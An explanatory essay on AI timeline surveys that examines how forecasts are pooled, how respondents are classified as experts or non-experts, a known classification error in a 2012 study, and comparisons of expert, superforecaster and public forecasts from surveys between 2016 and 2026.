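# Should non-experts count as much as experts in AI timeline surveys?

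## What AI timeline surveys ask and what weighting means

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists surveys that have asked AI experts for such forecasts, going back to 2009. Survey organisers ask many people the same question and combine the answers into a single date, which is usually the result that other people repeat.

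Most AI timeline surveys go to people who work on AI. Some go to people who don't, including the general public, skilled generalist forecasters, futurists, and amateurs. Weighting means deciding how much each person's forecast counts when combining the answers. It is hard to discuss sensibly without first looking at what the respondents are answering.

### How a timeline question works

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning roughly machines that do all or nearly all human work at least as well as people. Other surveys ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work. The exact definitions vary by survey. In the version that Grace and colleagues used, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents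 had to leave aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to consider what is feasible, whether or not it is adopted, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

Respondents then forecast when HLMI will arrive, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, they say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, the organisers choose three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years from now, and respondents estimate the chance of HLMI by each one. In both formats, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

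*My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a real answer of this kind. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. On a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, these three points lie on a rising line called the cumulative curve, F(t), which is the probability that AGI has arrived by year t. So F(2027) = 0.25 and F(2034) = 0.50, and the difference is the 25% chance that AGI arrives in those seven years. The next 25% is spread over eleven years. Joining the points with straight lines gives about 36% by 2030, a figure that does not appear in the essay.

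The median of that person's forecast is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, here 2034. The mean is the average of all possible arrival years, each counted in proportion to its probability. It can't be calculated here because a quarter of the probability falls at unspecified dates after 2045. If any of that probability is assigned to "never", the mean is infinite. This is one reason people quote medians.

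### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-known source of expert dates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers write to every author they can reach who recently published at leading AI venues. At first these were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the organisers added four more venues from 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, says the 2023 invitation went to around 20,000 researchers and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers paid people to take part, sent many reminders and heard back from 2,778, or 15%.

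The survey's 15% response rate is below the median of 26% in an analysis of 199 surveys that Grace cites. But the same analysis suggests a rate nearer 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people, and a comparable recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The organisers also have some evidence on whether the people who replied differ from those who didn't. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the base rate, and as a group they expected HLMI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Such checks only catch demographic differences, so they can't rule out that people with unusual views about timelines were more likely to answer.

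*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026. The newest forecasts in the series were therefore 21 months old when they appeared. The invitation went to 19,874 addresses and drew 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also reports a response rate of about 10%. The answers probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

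The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the last round come from Portfolio. Portfolio gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 round. The column on full automation of labor shows answers to a second question.

| Round | Venues | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
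|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 6 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates in the HLMI column barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year and five more in the next. Researchers put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and only 18 years away by the end of 2024. The questions stayed almost identical, so the rounds are about as comparable as survey rounds get.

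### Wording can matter more than who answers

As the last two columns show, the 2023 dates for HLMI and full automation of labor were 69 years apart, although the two seem to be nearly the same event. Full automation of labor is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would remain.

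The respondents can't explain this, because AI Impacts assigned people to questions at random. The 1,714 researchers who dated HLMI and the 774 who dated full automation should have held much the same opinions. Compare that with what happened when the organisers really did change whom they asked: the authors from the four venues added in 2023 gave answers similar to those from the original two. (Background isn't irrelevant. In the first three rounds researchers with a first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.)

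Grace and colleagues say they don't know where the gap comes from, but they point to differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents also had to estimate dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about such a hard case first may well lead people to give a later year. People may also take "task" to mean something short and well specified, and "occupation" to mean something that involves judgment and responsibility.

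Labels mislead specialists too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey question told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. If this misreading can appear in a report on forecasting methods, some busy researchers filling in the questionnaire probably made it too.

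Even when the definition stays the same, the question format changes the answer. In 2023, researchers given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the raw replies also conflict. The middle respondent reached 50% at 20 years in the first format, but in the second gave 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years.

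Adamczewski argues for merging the HLMI and full-automation answers into one estimate, because reporting them separately lets people choose the result they like. He finds that the earlier date has received far more coverage. His merged estimate, which also uses a different averaging method, is 2073. The same survey round can therefore yield 2047 for HLMI, 2116 for full automation, or 2073 for the two combined.

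Dates from different surveys, then, cannot be compared directly, and even a follow-up may not be comparable with the original. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that another team repeated the survey in 2019 but reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, which made much of the data unusable for comparison. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 22.3% of respondents said AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This result does not show that researchers brought their date forward from 2042 to the present, because the poll's definition is less demanding, its sample is tiny, and almost two years of AI progress separate the two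 sets of answers.

Surveys may also differ in whom they ask. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and high-performing forecasters alongside AI scientists. If the panel's date differs from the AI Impacts date, the cause could be the people, the wording, the format or the month of the survey. Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement remains when people share the same definition and the same information. But to find out whether experts and non-experts see the future differently, a survey has to ask both groups the same question, in the same format and at about the same time.

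### Median, mean and linear pool

Suppose three people answer the same question. Ana and Ben do AI research, and Cleo is a member of the public. Their median estimates are 2035, 2045 and 2090.

The simplest way to combine them is to take the median, the middle of the three years, which is 2045. The mean, their sum divided by three, is about 2057. If Cleo had said 2500, the median would stay the same, but the mean would rise to 2193. This sensitivity makes the mean unusable in real surveys. Nobody can forecast a date earlier than today, but there is no limit on how late a forecast can be, so a few enormous numbers outweigh all the others. Among the 2023 replies that Adamczewski tabulates, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310 years. For full automation of labor, the median was 70 years and the mean about 784,000.

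The third method averages probabilities instead of years. Pick a year, read off each person's probability that HLMI has arrived by then, take a weighted average, and repeat for every year. The result is a new cumulative curve, called the linear pool:

F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is person i's curve and wᵢ is their weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The combined date is the year in which the pooled curve crosses 50%. Extremely distant forecasts do little to distort this date, because a person who thinks HLMI is a million years away contributes a probability near zero for every year of interest.

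Below are the three people's probabilities in per cent, with three different poolings of them.

| By year | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Each person ⅓ | Each group ½ | Cleo 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 35 |
| 2040 | 62 | 38 | 7 | 35.7 | 28.5 | **50** |
| 2045 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 43.3 | 35 | 60 |
| 2050 | 78 | 60 | 12 | **50** | 40.5 | 69 |
| 2060 | 85 | 71 | 22 | 59.3 | **50** | 78 |
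| 2090 | 95 | 90 | 50 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 92.5 |

If each person gets a third of the weight, the pooled curve crosses 50% in 2050. The median answer is 2045 and the mean is 2057, even though all three figures come from the same people, weighted equally.

The headline dates of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI come from a linear pool of this sort. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves equally. The "median" expert forecast of 2047 is therefore the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the year the middle researcher gave.

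### Three meanings of "weighted equally"

Weighting Cleo's forecast equally with the researchers' forecasts could mean any of three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Counting non-experts as much as experts could mean giving each of n respondents a weight of 1/n, as in the first pooled column. But the largest group then dominates the result. If a survey reaches 100 researchers and 1,000 members of the public, the public has 91% of the weight, and the combined date is close to the public's date.

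Counting equally could mean giving researchers as a group half the weight and the public the other half, however many people are in each. In the small example, Ana and Ben now have a quarter each and Cleo has half, which moves the date from 2050 to 2060. In the larger survey, individual researchers have more weight than individual laypeople. Each researcher gets 0.5% and each layperson 0.05%, so one researcher counts as much as ten laypeople. If the survey recruited 10,000 laypeople instead of 1,000, one researcher would count as much as a hundred. The ratio depends on how many people the survey recruits, so it can change without any new evidence about anyone's judgment.

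Counting equally could also mean trusting an individual non-expert as much as an individual expert. If you had one forecast from each and knew nothing else about the two people, you would give both forecasts the same weight. The first two meanings are rules for counting, but this one is about how reliable the two kinds of people are, so evidence can bear on it. Equal trust doesn't commit anyone to one person, one vote. You could trust one layperson exactly as much as one researcher and still refuse to let a thousand laypeople outvote a hundred researchers ten to one, because a thousand people who have all read the same headlines may share the same mistake.

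Leaving non-experts out means giving them a weight of zero, as in the last column of the table, where the date falls to 2040. In the 2023 HLMI date of 2047, each of 1,714 researchers has a weight of 1/1,714 and everybody else has a weight of zero. That may be the right choice, but it needs defending like any other, and non-experts could also get a weight between zero and an equal share. If Cleo gets a tenth of the total weight and Ana and Ben split the rest, the combined date is about 2042.

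## Deciding who counts as an expert

Anyone who wants to weight experts and non-experts differently must first sort the respondents into groups, and sorting mistakes are hard to spot afterwards. If a survey gives non-experts zero weight but the organisers accidentally classify a science journalist as an expert, the journalist's forecast counts in full, and nobody can detect the error from the final date the survey reports.

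### What makes someone an expert

Organisers mostly sort people by what they have published, where they work, what they know about the subject, or how well they have forecast in the past.

Publication is the easiest criterion to check. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in the previous year at one of their chosen venues, so two organisers applying the rule would produce much the same list. But the rule includes a student whose only paper is about medical imaging and excludes an engineer who trains the largest models at a company that publishes nothing. A test based on employment includes the engineer, but it also includes colleagues who have never trained a model, unless the organisers look at job titles too. The resulting list goes out of date whenever someone changes jobs.

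Testing people's knowledge of the subject requires someone to decide what the subject is. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on what would happen if AI sped up AI research (METR, 2025). It surveyed eight "AI forecasting domain experts" and ten superforecasters. People who have studied the survey's question are the obvious ones to ask, but there are few of them, and the organisers have to judge for themselves who qualifies.

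A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone knows about AI. Superforecasters earn the name mainly in geopolitical tournaments, and someone can do that without having read a paper on machine learning. An AI researcher can also have an excellent forecasting record, and a survey that allows only one label per person would leave out one of her two qualifications.

### Who is on the LEAP panel

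The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey, in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* how they recruited the panel's three groups. The institute was still using these groups in the spring of 2026.

| Group | Who qualifies | People | Median time per survey | Pay per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
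| Experts | Prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers | 339 | 44 minutes | $167 |
| Superforecasters | Top 2% in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, or highly accurate on the public site Good Judgment Open | 60 | 90 minutes | $83 |
| Public | Engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies | 1,400 | 29 minutes | $8 |

Murphy and colleagues used a different rule to choose each kind of expert. For computer scientists, they started from the most-cited AI authors and lead authors on the best-reviewed papers at two conferences. For economists, they used citation rankings and the members of an existing panel of prominent US economists. Industry experts are mostly people credited on leading AI models, or technical staff at AI companies that have raised at least $500 million. Policy experts are research staff at think tanks that work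 on AI. The organisers also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

"Expert" is therefore a broad word here. Computer scientists and industry staff, the people closest to building AI systems, make up 152 of the 339. The other 187 are economists and policy researchers. Whether that is a good mix depends on the question. An economist may well know more than a computer scientist about how quickly firms adopt a new technology, and LEAP asks about adoption a great deal. If the question is when machines could do every task, adopted or not, it's less clear what advantage an economist has over a well-read outsider. (The choice has made little difference in LEAP so far, because the four kinds of expert give similar forecasts.)

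Murphy and colleagues give each of the four kinds of expert a quarter of the expert weight, regardless of how many people it includes. With 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, one economist counts as much as 1.75 policy researchers before any other adjustment.

Who ends up on the panel also depends on who agrees to take part. Of the 67 superforecasters the organisers invited, 60 are on the panel. Of the 4,013 people on the lists of potential experts, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. These experts differed from the group invited. 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The doubling in the share with Effective Altruism ties is hard to dismiss, even though the count is deliberately broad and includes anyone whose work focuses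 on AI safety.

To correct for this, the organisers give more weight to people from under-represented groups until the panel's proportions roughly match those of the original list. The overall results hardly change, which suggests that imbalances in the traits the organisers recorded made little difference. But the method assumes that the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't. After the adjustment, the employees who answered make up 16% of the expert weight, and each one counts about double. If their views are unusual among their colleagues, the extra weight makes the bias worse.

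The public group is unusual too, because its members had already stuck with demanding studies that ran for several weeks. Murphy and colleagues weight them to match the US population on age, income, education, party and other traits, but this weighting can't correct for their greater patience with long questionnaires. The gap between LEAP's experts and its public may well be smaller than the gap between experts and the general public.

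### Knowing AI and forecasting AI

Grace and colleagues call their respondents experts in AI research rather than in AI forecasting. They warn that these researchers may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. A researcher may understand very well why a training method fails but have no special insight into how much investors will put into AI in ten years.

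Psychologists' findings about expert judgment give another, more general reason for doubt. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) apply these findings to AI timelines in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They explain that experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and analyse objectively, and that experts above all need feedback, preferably at once. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. Someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI is predicting a single event, involving a machine that has never existed, and may be retired before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. Armstrong and Sotala list conditions that affect expert performance and find only one that clearly favours AI forecasters, which is that people expect them to make some errors.

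They also distinguish progress through grind from progress through insight. People are reasonably good at predicting grind, meaning work that mostly needs time and money. Video game studios, for example, are often too optimistic about release dates, but seldom ridiculously so. Predicting insight is much harder, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. An AI researcher who believes that human-level AI needs only more computing power and engineering can treat the forecast as a matter of grind. But that belief may be wrong, and the researcher has had no feedback on it either.

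Researchers now get more practice at forecasting than they did in 2012. LEAP includes questions that resolve within months and rewards accuracy, so its members can find out how good their short-term forecasts are. That may improve their judgment about next year's systems, but nobody can tell from those results whether they are good at forecasting HLMI. The 2023 survey answers depended so heavily on the question format that many researchers probably have no settled date in mind.

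Armstrong and Sotala point out that the same difficulties apply to non-experts, and that we also have no reason to trust a non-expert's opinion. They suggest judging an outsider's forecast purely on its argument, regardless of who made it. That seems right for journalists and amateurs, but it's too harsh on superforecasters, whose record is a reason to trust them even when they give no argument. Armstrong and Sotala also accept a good track record as a way of choosing between experts who disagree.

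### How a spreadsheet column became a finding

The 2012 paper also reported a result that seemed to strongly support treating experts and non-experts alike. Researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had collected 257 published predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. The paper compared 62 predictions by experts, meaning people with expertise in AI research, software or related fields, with 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs.

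The expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 (34%) of the expert predictions and 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts added any value on timelines. If they had been right, weights would hardly have mattered, because two groups with the same spread of dates give the same combined date however you weight them.

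Four years later Katja Grace noticed that the published dataset had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) describes what had probably happened. The spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with eight possible answers such as "causal model", "outside view" and "philosophical argument". Somebody had apparently read another of the answers, "expert authority", as meaning that the person was an expert.

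The label seems to have covered both experts who gave a date on intuition alone and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who backed up a date with a model or an argument would not get the label, and so was counted as a non-expert.

Grace's evidence is strong. In

 all, 62 predictions were labeled "expert authority" and 33 weren't, which exactly matches the numbers in the paper. No other column could plausibly have been the source. Sotala thought this must be what had happened, and both he and Armstrong accepted that the finding was based on an error.

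Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared at least once as an "expert" and at least once as a "non-expert", depending on how they had justified a particular prediction. These repeats made up only a little over 10% of the data. Other people were misclassified. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as experts.

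Errors like these tend to make a real difference between experts and non-experts look smaller. Suppose experts on average say 2040 and non-experts say 2080. If a quarter of the people in each group belong in the other, the group averages become 2050 and 2070, and the gap falls from 40 years to 20. In general, if a share e of each group is misclassified, the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the true gap.

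It is unclear how much this distorted the 2012 comparison. Grace found about ten obviously dubious entries out of 95, and misclassifying that many would shrink a gap between the groups by only about a fifth. She considered another 30 dubious for other reasons. If all of those were misclassified too, more than four-fifths of the gap would disappear. Armstrong and Sotala had also compared the groups by looking at graphs, and a moderate difference is easy to miss that way with 33 predictions in one group.

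### What survives

The data do not support the claim that expert and non-expert dates are indistinguishable. They show only that predictions labelled "expert authority" resemble the rest. This is not very interesting, because the label can depend on whether a forecaster mentions computer hardware, and Kurzweil's date, for example, doesn't change much whether or not he mentions it.

The psychological argument about feedback still stands because it didn't rely on the data. The finding that published predictions vary widely, often by fifty years, also stands. Armstrong and Sotala treat such disagreement as evidence against expertise, because if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, their training can't be what led them there. This is a good reason not to trust any one expert's date, but a weaker reason to ignore the average of many experts, since individual errors can partly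 cancel out.

The habit of placing AI about twenty years away also partly survives. For Grace's 2016 article, Armstrong charted the predictions again, using four groups that AI Impacts had already sorted them into. Among AGI researchers, people working specifically on general human-level AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers, and 13% for everyone else. Half of that last group put AI more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of AGI researchers. These percentages are less precise than they look. The last group's 13% and 50%, for example, are what one and four people out of eight would give.

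The corrected data show a difference between the groups' dates, but not that the experts' dates are better. The original paper had already noted that experts might be more accurate even if their dates looked the same as those of non-experts.

### The reclassified medians

AI Impacts cleaned up the collection and classified the people in it. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, this meant removing duplicates, survey results that somebody had entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. With a few additions, the 95 predictions became 65. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians for predictions made since 2000:

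| Group | People | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

Each recorded year is roughly the first in which a person's statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. If someone says that AI will obviously exist by 3000, the dataset records 3000, even though the person may expect it much sooner, so the recorded dates are more likely to be too late than too early. The predictions were also made over a period of at least twelve years, and the "others" are six people who published a prediction, so they can't represent the general public.

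To see what the classification does, take the average of the group medians, counting each group by its number of people:

(13 × 2033 + 16 × 2051 + 6 × 2031 + 6 × 2101) ÷ 41 ≈ 2050

The next table repeats this for different choices of who is in. The last column gives each group the same weight instead.

| Groups included | Weighted by people | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2050 | 2054 |
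| All except "others" | 2041 | 2038 |
| The two research groups | 2043 | 2042 |

Leaving out six people moves the date from 2050 to 2041. The researchers alone give a date of 2043. Adding the futurists moves it to 2041, while adding the "others" instead moves it to about 2053. Whether including non-experts makes the date earlier or later therefore depends on which non-experts they are.

An average of medians is only a teaching device, and nobody should report one as the combined date. The median of all 41 predictions is 2042, eight years earlier than the 2050 in the table. Most of the difference comes from the "others", whose median of 2101 raises the average but who contribute only six of the 41 predictions to the pooled median. The groups are also very small. With six people, the median is halfway between the third and fourth answers, so reclassifying one person can shift it by many years.

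Grace (2015) explains in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that a colleague classified people quickly, mostly from his own knowledge of the field, with some searching online. He didn't think he had looked at the predicted dates first, but he probably knew some of them already. Grace suspects he may have been more willing to call someone a futurist if that person sounded confident about futuristic technology. If so, the futurists' early median date would partly reflect how he chose them. She advises against reading much into the contrast between futurists and "others".

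The gap between AGI researchers' and AI researchers' forecasts is based on more people and is harder to explain away. About 85% of AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. "Expert" samples usually mix the two groups, and Grace estimates that the mixture alone can move the median by around two decades.

### Optimists join the field

Grace gives three explanations for why AGI researchers expect human-level AI so much sooner. They may know something others don't, because they are closest to the work. They may also be too optimistic about their own projects, as most people are. The third explanation is selection, since researchers who think that human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it.

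Selection can produce early dates even if nobody is biased or has inside knowledge. Imagine ten computer science students whose guesses are 2030, 2035, 2040 and so on up to 2075. Suppose their average, about 2052, is correct. The three most optimistic become AGI researchers, and the others choose something that seems more likely to work in their lifetimes. A survey of AGI researchers now gives an average of 2035, which is about 17 years too early. Surveying more people doesn't help, because if the field recruits this way, the average of ten thousand AGI researchers will also be about 17 years too early.

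Grace finds it hard to imagine that selection explains none of the gap, and I expect most readers would agree, but it is hard to tell how much it explains. If AGI researchers know more, we should give their forecasts more weight, but if optimists were more likely to join the field, we should adjust their dates or survey a wider population. Grace considered whether the shape of each group's distribution could distinguish the three explanations, but they all predict similar curves and fit the data about equally well. More than one explanation can also be true, since someone may join a field because they have seen good evidence that it will soon succeed.

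A second filter applies to collections of published predictions like this one, because people who volunteer a prediction are, as AI Impacts notes, likely to have something exciting to say or a strong agenda. A researcher who vaguely supposes that AI will take several decades has little reason to write an article about it. This filter can distort the late end of the range as well as the early end. An outsider who thinks that human-level AI is a century away, or impossible, may publish because everyone else seems so excited, and a few such people could account for much of the "others" median.

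### A rule for sorting people

A good rule for who counts as an expert uses facts that someone can check without knowing the person's forecast. For a timeline survey, the organisers could record in separate columns whether each person has published at a named AI venue or held a technical AI job in the past five years, works on the economics or policy of AI, has met a stated standard in scored forecasting tournaments, and is known for public predictions about technology. The five-year limit is arbitrary, but the organisers should set it before they see any answers.

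Anyone who passes the first test is an AI researcher, and anyone who passes only the second is another kind of domain expert. Among the rest, those with the forecasting record are superforecasters, those known for their predictions are futurists, and those recruited without regard to any of these criteria are the general public. A researcher with a tournament record keeps both labels, so that an analyst can check whether counting her as a superforecaster instead changes the result. Another column should say how each person joined the sample, because invited respondents and volunteers are selected differently. Two people should do the sorting separately, without seeing the forecast dates, and publish the columns along with the number of cases on which they disagreed.

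Expert labels are suspect if the same person appears in two groups that are supposed to exclude each other, or if the label depends on how someone argued rather than on who they are. The spreadsheet of 2012 data showed both problems. The names in a category called "other" or "non-expert" are also worth checking, since it may combine journalists, philosophers and professional forecasters who share only the fact that they didn't qualify as experts. Another check is to move the two or three most doubtful people to another group and recalculate the combined date. If it shifts by several years, the groups are too small or too vague to justify weighting one above another.

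## Measuring how far non-expert dates differ

In 2017 and 2018, non-experts expected human-level AI decades sooner than researchers did, but in 2025 and 2026 the public mostly expected slower progress than experts did. Only a few surveys have asked experts and non-experts comparable questions, and none treats futurists as a separate group. The comparisons below are therefore between experts, superforecasters and several different samples of non-experts.

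### Readers of an article about poker

For *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018), Walsh asked 849 people the same question in January and February 2017. Two hundred had published at one of two leading AI conferences. Another 101 were robotics experts, who had published at a leading robotics conference or were fellows of a professional society. The remaining 548 were readers of *The Conversation*, a news site that publishes articles by academics. They were invited to take the survey at the end of an article about a computer program beating some of the world's best poker players and a study of the jobs that machines might take over.

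Walsh defined HLMI as the point when a computer can match or beat a typical person in most professions. This definition is easier to meet than the one in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which covers every task. For each of three probabilities, respondents picked one of eight answers: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100, or never. Walsh interpolated between the two nearest options to find each group's median.

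| Chance of HLMI | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

At 50% probability, the two expert groups' median dates are only four years apart, while the readers' median is 22 years earlier than the AI experts'. At 90%, the gap between readers and experts is about half a century, but this figure is less reliable because the "after 2100" option has no end year. A median of 2109 or 2118 therefore depends on the end year chosen for the calculation.

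Before giving any dates, respondents marked which of 70 occupations they thought machines were likely to take over within two decades. The readers marked 36.5 on average, the AI experts 31.1 and the robotics experts 29.0. Readers and experts disagreed most about the job of economist, which 39% of readers but only 12% of experts marked. People who gave earlier dates for HLMI also tended to mark more occupations, so the readers' early dates didn't come only from confusion about what a 50% chance means.

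These readers don't represent the general public, since 85% had a degree and 40% reported an annual income of at least $100,000. Walsh thought it reasonable to assume that most were not AI or robotics experts, but AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, a summary of the study, notes that he doesn't seem to have asked. It also notes that the table of occupation answers includes 473 non-experts rather than 548, and that the paper doesn't explain why. Since the HLMI question came last, it is unclear how many readers' answers the 2039 figure is based on.

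Walsh also compared his results with an earlier survey of experts. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people working in AI about HLMI, using the same definition. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance was 2040, one year from the median for Walsh's readers and 21 years from the median for his AI experts. Two groups surveyed as experts can therefore differ by about as much as experts and non-experts do in a single survey. The largest group in the earlier survey, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, and 64% of that conference's delegates replied, compared with 31% of everyone invited. Walsh had expected AGI researchers to give early dates.

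### Two thousand Americans

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined HLMI as machines that can perform almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human can. The table shows the median answers, in per cent, from *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

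| Respondents | People | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 54 | 70 | 88 |
| No computer science or engineering degree | 1,805 | 54 | 70 | 88 |
| Computer science or engineering degree | 195 | 50 | 70 | 73 |

Zhang and Dafoe then combined the answers in a linear pool, as in the 2016 survey of researchers. The public's combined forecast reached 50% in 2026 and the researchers' in 2061, a difference of 35 years.

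A technical degree made little difference to when people expected HLMI. People with one gave a slightly lower probability for 2028, the same probability for 2038, and a clearly lower one for 2068. The 2068 difference hardly affects when a group reaches 50%. If people expected HLMI early just because they knew little about computers, this group should have been much closer to the researchers. But an engineering degree needn't include any AI, so the comparison doesn't show how knowledge of AI itself would affect forecasts.

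The researchers' definition was the stricter of the two. One of GovAI's two reasons for doubting that this explains the gap is that the gap seems too large. This isn't very convincing, because the researchers' own 2016 answers about tasks and occupations were 75 years apart.

The other reason is a pilot study from July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Respondents gave median probabilities of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067, also much more optimistic than the researchers' forecasts. The wording GovAI quotes from the pilot, about computers that can "operate with the intelligence of an average human being", describes a much easier target than the researchers' definition, although GovAI says the pilot used that definition. The pilot therefore doesn't show what the public would have said about the harder target.

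Walsh's survey is better evidence that definitions don't explain the whole gap, because experts and readers saw the same definition and the readers' date was still 22 years earlier. It is unknown how much of the 35-year gap comes from the definitions.

### The gap since 2025

The best recent comparison comes from LEAP, which puts the same questions to all three of its groups. Murphy and colleagues analysed 68 forecasts from its first three surveys, in 2025, leaving out questions where it wasn't clear which answer meant faster progress. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and significantly more in 21%. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the rest.

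Some of the gaps were large. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the experts expected AI to score 75% by 2030 and the public expected 50%.

Individual forecasts overlap much more than these medians suggest. Given the average difference that Murphy and colleagues report, a randomly chosen expert will forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. Knowing which group someone belongs to therefore tells you little about their forecast.

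Superforecasters were closer to the experts. The two groups didn't differ significantly in 69% of the forecasts, and where they did, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for the superforecasters. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters also expected slower progress than a small group of experts.

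By the spring of 2026, superforecasters were giving earlier dates than experts. In LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

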